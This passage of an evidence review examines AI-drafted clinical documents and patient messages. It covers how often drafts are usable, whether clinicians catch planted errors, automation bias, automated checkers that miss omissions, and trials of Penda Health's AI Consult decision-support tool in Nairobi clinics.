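The model's access to the record limits what it can answer. Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, reports on a 2023–2024 pilot of Epic's tool, then running on GPT-3.5, at an American academic medical centre. For general messages, the model received the patient's age, allergies and appointments but no clinic notes, because of privacy rules and cost. It could not have drafted a useful reply to a patient who asked, "Should I still do what we discussed last week?"

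Drafts seem to improve when the system has fuller access to records. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared Epic's drafts with those from the Mayo Clinic's own system, which could search the hospital record and a radiotherapy database. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing their source. They thought that about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The in-house drafts were much more complete, but the difference in correctness was smaller. The figures are probably too high for an ordinary inbox, because the hospital had designed its system for this department and the team left out messages that depended on earlier conversations or attached images. The team did not measure editing time.

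### What 201 drafts got right and wrong

Lee and another primary care physician reviewed 201 drafts from the pilot, checking how well each built rapport, asked for and gave information, set out next steps and responded to emotion. They found only strengths in 26.4%, only faults in 27.4%, and both in the rest.

The drafts were good at polite phrases and common next steps. They were weakest at giving information, with faults in 44.3% of drafts and strengths in 21.4%. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft explained blood donation. Another asked for a specific blood test, and the draft approved the request, although a doctor would have wanted to ask more questions before ordering it.

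The two physicians said they would use, on average, 56.5% of the drafts for general messages, but many of those needed major edits. They would have used only about three in ten of all the drafts with light editing or none. Six clinicians had helped develop the model's instructions. Two dropped out early, and the other four voted against adopting the tool. Today's models are much better than GPT-3.5, but a better model would still lack the clinic notes.

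### The Dartmouth study

The largest study of drafted replies is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, ACL 2026), from Dartmouth College. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a rural health system. They kept about 144,000 for training models and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. The six models were three small ones that a hospital can run itself (Llama3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS).

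Working with doctors and nurses, the team identified eight themes in good replies and counted how often each appeared. The middle column below gives the average for the three small models with minimal instructions, and the last column gives the average for the same models after training with the team's method, TADPOLE. The method uses pairs of replies to the same message to teach the model to prefer replies that handle the themes better.

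| Replies containing | Clinicians | Small models | After TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Before this training, the models explained and advised where a clinician would often have asked a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who was worried about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The contrast in the table may be somewhat too strong, because paid clinicians wrote many of the human replies with the eight themes in front of them, and they probably asked more questions than a doctor with a full inbox would.

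To estimate how much editing each draft needed, the team compared it with a clinician's own reply to the same message. Another model matched the two texts sentence by sentence. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that could stay, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which ranges from 0 when the texts have no matching content to 1 when the draft needs no editing.

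TADPOLE raised the small models' average score from 0.10 to 0.14 on real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on partly synthetic ones. The best model trained this way reached 0.25, and Gemini reached 0.26 with a prompt that described the themes. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these two scores as 25% to 26% less editing.

That reading is generous, because Gemini's precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have to delete four fifths of the draft and still write more than half of her reply. Whether this saves work depends on how long reading and deleting take, which the study did not measure. However, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when the team used it as a draft for another clinician. Good replies to the same message can differ a lot, and a busy doctor might accept a draft she would have written differently.

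The method's benefit was also narrower than Dartmouth's account suggests. According to that account, the team applied TADPOLE to all six models, but the paper reports it only for the three small ones. Claude scored 0.25 without adaptation and 0.22 when the prompt included the themes. TADPOLE's main achievement was to bring a small model that can run inside a hospital close to the level of the large commercial ones.

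### When editing takes longer than writing

A draft saves time only if reading, checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the reply. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply herself, one minute to read a draft and check it against the record, and another minute to correct a good draft. A good draft saves her a minute, but a bad one takes her a minute longer than having no draft, because she reads it and then writes her own reply.

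| Good drafts among ten | Time with drafts | Time without |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 36 minutes | 30 minutes |

The drafts save the doctor time only if more than half of them are good. If she could recognise a bad draft in 15 seconds, more than two good ones in ten would be enough. A tool that drafts replies only to messages it handles well could therefore save more time than one that drafts a reply to everything.

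Clinicians have used few drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, found average use of no more than 20% in American pilots. Studies that measured time found no significant saving, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. In one pilot, clinicians reported lower workload and exhaustion although they had saved no time, as some users of ambient scribes did.

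The table breaks down the time clinicians spent on replies, based on the Dutch hospital's logs. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started with the draft in 58% of cases, but often deleted nearly all of it. The times are medians, so the parts do not add up exactly to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
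| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, with more than a tenth kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, with less than a tenth kept | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who kept the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more before they started writing. Their replies were longer, with a median of 54 words against 34, so patients got more text for about the same effort. Clinicians chose how to reply and may have used drafts for different kinds of message, so the table cannot show how drafts would affect an average inbox. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, but that the effort of reviewing them may cancel out the saving.

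Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors edit less than 30% of it. He says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that rewriting 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch. Drafts of emergency discharge notes saved more time in Seoul, where Song and colleagues found that doctors who edited them cut their median writing time by more than half.

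Clinicians seem to reject the worst drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.69 errors per draft among the 1,438 that clinicians discarded and 0.27 among the 132 they used. The drafts they used still had 36 errors in total, and the count does not show how many clinicians corrected before sending. In a simulation with invented messages from cancer patients, included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Because doctors can save time by checking less, other researchers have planted errors in portal drafts to see how many doctors notice.

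## Whether clinicians catch the errors, and what helps them

Biro and colleagues studied how many errors doctors notice in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a planted error.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the urgency of symptoms that pointed to a blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

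In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the errors, and each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only five noticed the error in the reply about a child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 sent each draft with its error intact, so at least four per draft edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that judged whether doctors were checking drafts by counting edits would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

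In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one error to a simulated patient. They had no way of knowing this, and doctors in practice seldom find out about such errors either.

Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis from the message alone. A doctor who has not kept up with vaccination guidance would also give outdated advice without a draft. In a real inbox, doctors know many of the patients, which should help, but they also have more messages and less time. With only 20 physicians, a 65% miss rate for a single error is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%, and even 43% would be poor for a final check.

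### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial that its researchers posted as a preprint in October 2026. They assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to receive a discharge document that staff either put together from standard templates or edited from a draft by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 59 with template documents and 58 with AI-drafted ones.

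The main outcome was how well families understood the visit, judged by how closely their account at follow-up matched the record. Understanding was no better in the AI-assisted group (difference between groups −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). Assessors found no discrepancy with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, and by the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 58 records still allows a true rate of up to about 5%.

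Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. How many errors they caught depended heavily on the type.

| Error in the draft | Number | Caught | Catch rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

Unsupported additions count as fabrications here. Wrongly expanding an abbreviation is an inaccuracy, because the abbreviation is in the source and the model has misread it. For example, "PE" can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The numbers are small, but the two intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

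A fabrication probably stands out because it describes something the clinician doesn't remember doing. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably harder to notice, because it appears where the right expansion should be, in a sentence that otherwise matches the notes. The clinician who typed the shorthand may also read her own meaning into the draft. To check it properly, she has to go back to the abbreviation and ask what else it could stand for, which few people do with their own notes.

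The clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors (55%) across both types, but that figure depends on the mix, so a single catch rate would be misleading. The table applies the catch rate for each type to 100 errors in different proportions.

| Additions | Wrong expansions | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 76 | 24 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 33 | 67 |

The clinicians in all three rows are equally careful. If two hospitals report catch rates of 76% and 33%, the difference may be due entirely to the kinds of errors their software makes.

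A catch rate can fall when a tool improves. Suppose the supplier of the tool in the middle row stops it from adding anything unsupported. Only the 50 wrong expansions remain, and clinicians catch about 14 of them. Their catch rate drops from 55% to 27%, but the number of errors that reach the record also drops, from 45 to about 36. For patients, the number of errors left in the signed document matters more than the share clinicians catch.

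In the trial itself, 20 of the 44 errors remained in the records, about one for every three AI-assisted records. None was serious. A hospital could still prevent many such errors before any clinician sees the draft by having the software expand abbreviations from a list that the hospital maintains and leave ambiguous ones as the clinician wrote them.

### How a good draft lowers a reviewer's guard

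Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is partly learned from experience. A doctor who has read several good drafts in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be good. In Biro's study, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing mostly drafts without planted errors made the physicians less vigilant, and note that complacency tends to grow as automation becomes more reliable.

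Better software can therefore bring less benefit than its error rate suggests. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch 60% of those, so that four in every 100 documents go out with an error. A new version then halves the error rate to 5%, but because doctors now rarely find an error, they check less carefully and catch only 20%. Four in every 100 documents still go out with an error. These figures are hypothetical, and real doctors' attention may hold up better, but a hospital can't assume that halving the errors in drafts will halve the errors in its records.

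Biro and colleagues list other possible causes. One is confirmation bias, in which a reviewer looks for signs that the draft agrees with what she already thinks. A plausible answer can also stop her from considering alternatives. The reply about stomach viruses would have seemed reasonable for a vomiting child, and a doctor who starts from "stomach virus" has to question that explanation before she gets to diabetes. Tired doctors are less likely to make that effort.

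*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023. Each had two versions of the hospital course, the narrative part of a discharge summary, one written by a physician and the other by Epic's tool. Ten residents spent ten minutes on a patient's record and then had three minutes for editing. They were not told who or what had written each version, which separates the effect of fluent text from trust in machines.

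The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Most changes were to wording, since the meaning shifted by only 2.4% and 4.9%. Eight senior hospitalists then compared the edited versions and rated them about equal overall. They found the model-drafted versions more complete but also found more fabrications in them.

The residents edited the model's drafts less, and for the most part those drafts probably needed less editing. Relative to the spread of their ratings, the hospitalists preferred the model on completeness about twice as strongly as they preferred the physicians on fabrications. But the model's extra fabrications remained after editing. Unless the residents recognised the model's style, they can't have trusted its drafts because a machine wrote them. Readers seem to check well-organised prose less carefully, whoever wrote it.

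The residents also had only three minutes, which is enough to improve sentences but not to check each statement against the record of a four- to eight-day stay. However, they knew that editing was their whole task, whereas a doctor on a busy ward may spend less than three minutes on it.

William Small, who led the study, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that users need to know which types of error a tool makes and how convincing its text can be. Such warnings are easy to give, but to follow them, busy people must stay suspicious of text that is usually right.

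### Whether omissions are harder for people to see

It is unclear whether human reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors, as might be expected when there is nothing on the page to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of three scribes, compared published figures and found that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They conclude that people, like LLM judges, miss omissions, but no more often than other errors.

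That comparison is based on four drafts, and the task made omissions easier to spot than they are on a ward. The only source was a short message on the same screen as the reply, and the missing content was usually medical judgement, such as advice to seek urgent care, which a doctor could supply from general knowledge. General knowledge would not help someone notice that a discharge summary had left out an abnormal blood test from the fourth day, because she would have to know about that result.

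In Stanford's pilot of drafted discharge summaries, doctors reported omissions in a quarter of the drafts they rated. The team wrote that these omissions "were identifiable during physician review", as TechTarget quotes them. But the reviewing doctors reported the omissions themselves, so the figure excludes any they missed. To count those, someone would have to read the whole record independently, as the hospitalists in San Francisco did.

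### What review is still worth

Even a weak check by a clinician can be much better than none. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones and with documents that doctors wrote alone. The researchers randomly assigned 21 physicians in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to write with or without a drafting tool, and 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. The tool, developed by the department and a software company, used a small Gemini model to pull facts from the record into a template.

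In Kyoto, specialists who did not know the source of each document rated the unedited drafts lowest. They rated the drafts that physicians had reviewed above the documents that physicians wrote alone in most areas of quality. In Seoul, by contrast, Song and colleagues found that editing slightly lowered the drafts' scores for correctness and completeness. Both results can be right, because the Seoul drafts already scored above the doctors' handwritten notes and needed little correction, while the Kyoto drafts came from a small, fast model and needed much more.

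Only one specialist rated each Kyoto case, so the trial can't show how closely a second specialist would have agreed. The two specialists who had written the invented records rated three of the cases between them. They at least knew exactly what each document should contain, which most raters don't when they look for omissions.

Reviewing the drafts used up much of the time they saved. With drafts, the physicians finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster but took about 53 seconds longer on referral letters, a net saving of about six seconds across the two documents. Either difference could be due to chance. A referral letter took under three minutes to write without a draft, and the physicians had just written up the same patient, so reading a draft carefully may have been slower than typing what they already had in mind.

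A reviewed draft should be compared with the document the doctor would otherwise have written, which has errors too. In the San Francisco study of hospital admissions, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. If reviewers add no errors of their own, they have to remove more than about 37% of those in the draft (1 − 1.82/2.91) to end up with fewer errors than the physicians' summaries had.

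Biro's physicians caught about a third of errors, which would be slightly too few to bring the model's summaries level with physician-written ones. The clinicians in the children's emergency department caught 55%, which would be more than enough. The required share is higher for harm than for errors: the model's summaries scored 0.84 for possible harm and the physicians' 0.36, so review would have to remove 57% of the harm. The children's trial can't show whether reviewers would manage that, because none of its errors was serious. The calculation only applies rates from one setting to another, but it shows that doctors missing most errors does not settle whether drafts make records worse.

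Doctors' own notes can differ substantially from the conversation. Fox and colleagues needed error-free notes to test automated checkers, so they used the clinician-written notes that accompany two public collections of consultations. All 98 usable notes differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind in the first collection. Some notes also stated a guess as fact, as when one doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good short note leaves out much of what a patient says, but recording an uncertain diagnosis as definite is a mistake in ordinary practice too.

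### Links from each statement to its source

After its study, NYU Langone changed the tool so that every fact in a drafted summary links to the note it came from. Stanford's discharge tool had similar links. A reviewer who doubts a statement can use the link to check it in seconds, instead of searching the record or letting it pass.

Links should work best against fabrications, because an invented splint has no note to link to. They could also help with abbreviations if the reviewer sees the original "PE" next to the expanded version. But a link confirms only that something in the record supports the statement. If colleagues have copied a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia from note to note, the link leads to one of those notes and makes the reviewer more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Links in a visit note have the same weakness when they lead to a transcript in which the speech recognition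 got the drug's name wrong.

Reviewers are unlikely to click on every link. Checking a summary of about 60 statements, the average for Epic's tool at Mount Sinai, would take ten minutes at ten seconds per statement, while the Kyoto physicians needed about seven and a half minutes to write a whole summary by hand. Reviewers will probably check only the statements that look odd to them, but the errors missed in the children's trial were the ones that looked normal.

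There is little evidence so far that links help clinicians catch errors. In the heart failure pilot described earlier, physicians who relied on linked summaries often finished sooner without losing accuracy, but we can infer little from this about how many planted errors they would have caught. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial to compare note quality and time between clinicians with and without its tool. Because that trial would test the tool as a whole, measuring the effect of the links would require a separate comparison of drafts with and without them.

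### Automated checkers

Software can also check every statement, which no clinician has time to do. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built *VeriFact*, which checks text that a model has drafted from a patient's record. It splits the text into simple statements, searches the record for passages relevant to each one, and uses a language model to decide whether they support it. *VeriFact* agreed with clinicians on more than 90% of statements.

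Agreement rates of this kind are hard to interpret without knowing how many statements were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements lack support in the record. Software that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and catch none of the errors. Two checkers that each agree with the clinicians on 93% of the statements, and so disagree on 70, could also catch different numbers of errors.

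| | Unsupported statements caught | Sound statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 15 of 50 | 35 |
| Checker B | 50 of 50 | 70 |

A hospital would much rather have B, but the agreement rate doesn't show the difference between the two. Buyers should ask what share of errors a checker catches and what share of correct text it flags, both measured on documents like their own.

A checker's accuracy also depends on the record it searches. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study outside medicine, researchers asked language models whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a list of which documents had replaced which. With a correct list, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted entries from the list, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they worked from the texts alone, and they usually did not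 comment on it. Labelling the list as incomplete brought three of the four models most of the way back to their text-only level, but their false alarms also returned.

Something similar could happen with a medication list. If the list still includes a blood thinner that a patient has stopped taking, a checker that relies on it will approve a summary with instructions to continue the drug, even if a nurse has noted that she stopped. Marking the list as possibly out of date could make the software check the notes as well. This would take very little effort to try, but the evidence comes from a different task, and a hospital would have to accept more false alarms.

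### Why checkers miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested whether automated checkers can detect missing information by building 500 pairs of visit notes that were identical except for one flaw. The flaw was a missing fact, such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic, in 298 pairs and an added or altered detail in the other 202. Language models scored each note against the transcript in eight different set-ups, and the team measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the correct one. Random guessing would get this right half the time.

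The checkers judged 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was added or altered content, counting ties as half, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. They did even worse at judging a single note without a paired version, which is how a hospital would use them. Two set-ups that told the model to look for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct notes.

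Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, probably because a checker works by finding evidence for what the note says. It can search the transcript for an invented examination and find no support, but a missing allergy gives it no sentence to start from. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues that found the same weakness outside medicine. Models found inserted text far more reliably than deleted text, even with the original and edited documents side by side.

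Changing the instructions helped little. Composo, the authors' company, used a checker in its own production evaluations whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". When the line was deleted, the share of flawed notes the checker flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The checker wrongly flagged 12.1% of correct notes with all three versions of the prompt. Asking eight times and combining the answers, or having an optimisation program rewrite the prompt, brought no usable gain within the limits the team set. A hospital might still ask its supplier whether the checker's instructions mention omissions, because if the checker is told to ignore them, a clean result doesn't show that the note is complete.

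The model did better when it first listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then checked the note for each one. The question "Is anything missing?" is replaced by specific ones such as "Does the note record the allergy?" The team tried this as a chain of separate steps, in which the model lists the facts before it sees the note, and as one long prompt, in which the model gets the transcript and the note together and has room to reason.

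| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A physician among the authors judged ten of the cases in which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary checker disagreed about a note. The physician did not know which checker had given which answer, and agreed with the step-by-step method in all ten.

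These are large improvements on a very low base. In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have an omission. The long prompt would flag 57 of them and miss 97. It would also flag 52 of the 846 notes without an omission, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. The separate steps would flag 38 and miss 116, with 23 false alarms. Each flag from the separate steps names the missing fact, so a doctor can quickly confirm or dismiss it, and a few false alarms are tolerable.

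The sums depend on the rates carrying over to real notes, which they only partly do. On notes from the commercial scribes, the team had to reset the thresholds before the long prompt worked well. Both methods also miss an omission when the fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding that a scribe leaves out of the examination section but mentions in the conclusion. A doctor reading the whole note may not mind, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will miss the finding.

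Composo has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary checkers fail and that a better one exists. There is independent support for the claim that ordinary checkers fail. DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, found that models judging whether clinical text is complete did little better than chance.

Error-checking software can also shift automation bias from the draft to the alerts. A doctor who sees three flagged statements will check those three, and she may assume the rest of the note is correct. If the software misses 63% of the notes with an omission, that assumption will be wrong for most of the notes that have one. Showing her the list of facts the software looked for might be safer than showing only the alerts, because she could then notice if something is missing from the list.

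Reviewers could use the procedure without software. Before opening a draft, a doctor could think of the few facts it must contain, such as the new diagnosis, the stopped medicine and the overdue test, and then look for each. Physicians at Stanford did something like this when they picked three essential facts per patient to test a drafting tool. It is unclear whether this helps people as much as it helps models, but it takes less than a minute and makes the doctor form her own view before reading the draft.

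### Leaving unknown fields blank

Some errors arise because software fills in a field it should have left empty. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, scribes invented patients' names and sex and recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. A reviewer who sees a complete form has no reason to suspect that one entry is a guess. An entry of "not discussed" would show her where information was missing.

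In a related finding, Fu and colleagues' benchmark showed that models recovered much of their ability to notice deleted text when a placeholder marked each deletion. An evaluator usually can't add these placeholders without already knowing what is missing, but a template can show gaps because it lists in advance the subjects a note should cover. If it has a fixed heading for allergies, for example, a forgotten allergy question leaves a visible gap. Doctors may not respond as the models did, though, and a reader who sees "not discussed" 15 times in every note will soon skip over it, so the template needs to have few headings.

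How a note marks missing information matters, because an empty space after "Allergies" could mean that the patient has none, that nobody asked, or that the microphone missed the answer. In the audit, the patient's reply about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. "None known" would have been just as unfounded, and possibly more dangerous if the patient did have an allergy. If the note had said "Answer not audible", the doctor would have known to ask again.

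A model told to leave missing information blank may still fill it in, but ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. If an appointment took place by telephone, the software can remove the physical examination heading before the model starts writing. It can also copy the patient's name, sex and date of birth from the record, as the nursing handover tool in Taiwan already does with vital signs. The remaining blanks are most useful if the clinician sees the draft while the patient is still there to answer questions.

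## When a draft gives clinical advice: tests and regulation

An ambient scribe gives advice when its note includes a clinical idea that nobody in the room raised. In the earlier example, a woman's chest feels tight on the stairs and her doctor orders an ECG. A draft that records the tightness and the ECG documents the visit. If it adds "Possible angina. Consider referral to cardiology", it also gives the doctor a suggested diagnosis and a next step, in the same format as the doctor's own findings.

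The model that condenses the transcript can already list causes of a tight chest, so the supplier needs only a new instruction, and perhaps a button, to add such suggestions. The MHRA points out that suppliers can quickly add complex functions to a product they launched for paperwork. Derksen and colleagues found that some doctors already ask their scribe for clinical help, without waiting for suppliers to add it.

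Advice is also harder to review than a summary. The doctor can check "chest tightness on stairs" against what she heard, but she has to judge "possible angina" from her own medical knowledge, and she needs the advice most when she lacks that knowledge.

### Advice in Nairobi's clinics

Much of the evidence on how such advice works in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients there on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, comments on notes the clinician types but does not draft them, so the effect of the advice can be tested largely separately from the effect of drafting.

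In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had done so. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but the reviewers found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of those 115 visits, the clinician put some or all of the potentially harmful advice into the final note. The reviewers found no resulting harm to patients.

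The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and they also judged that the advice had reduced the risk in 118 visits. It therefore reduced risk more often than it added risk. But clinicians followed more than half of the harmful advice, even though they changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all visits. This may be because a recommended medicine is easier to act on than a recommended question or examination. Some clinicians may also have already planned to give the medicine the model recommended.

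Penda's quality team had earlier scored 99 of the tool's answers and found none harmful. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two teams probably applied different standards. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers counted minor concerns as well as major ones. At the 2.5% rate for major concerns alone, the chance of finding none would be about 8%, so luck could explain the difference.

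Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run without a click. Whenever the clinician moves out of a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Penda's instructions and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow lights up a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge, though she can then carry on as before.

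Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic got the tool; 57 got it and 49 did not. The two groups saw 39,579 patients (the abstract gives 39,849, which doesn't match the paper's group totals). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

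The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The table converts these relative reductions into approximate shares of visits, using the paper's figures for how many visits it took to prevent one error.

| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
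| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the panel saw a treatment error in about half of the visits. The panel's standard may have been strict, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed on whether the treatment was wrong (agreement was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The physicians on the panel also saw only the notes, so if a clinician asked how long a cough had lasted but didn't type the answer, it would look to the panel as if they hadn't asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study those who had it wrote about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for their colleagues. Errors in history-taking fell the most, as expected if the tool improved the notes more than the care. Better note-taking is a less likely explanation for the drop in treatment errors, because the notes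 include the prescription itself.

Much of the benefit depended on Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first weeks, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues who couldn't see the software's output. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%. Before these efforts, treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance.

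Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. Patients did not clearly feel the benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour is also a doubtful guide to quality, since those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the treatment they wanted.

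OpenAI paid for the study, its staff helped to write the paper, and it selected the physicians on the panel. The paper includes cases in which the tool did not help. An infant with low oxygen died although the software had issued several red warnings, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was still unreliable. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The software, running in the background without showing its output to the clinician, had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

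### Whether patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the same tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and an independent panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

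Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish an effect on patients. The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other. If treatment failed more often there regardless of clinician, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse.

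The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. Power simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Most of the patients had fevers or infections, and about 98% in both groups had no treatment failure during the two weeks, so there was little room for the advice to improve outcomes.

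Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. His heart rate was high, and a yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would have sent him home without the alert, and the defect might then not have caused trouble within the trial's 14 days.

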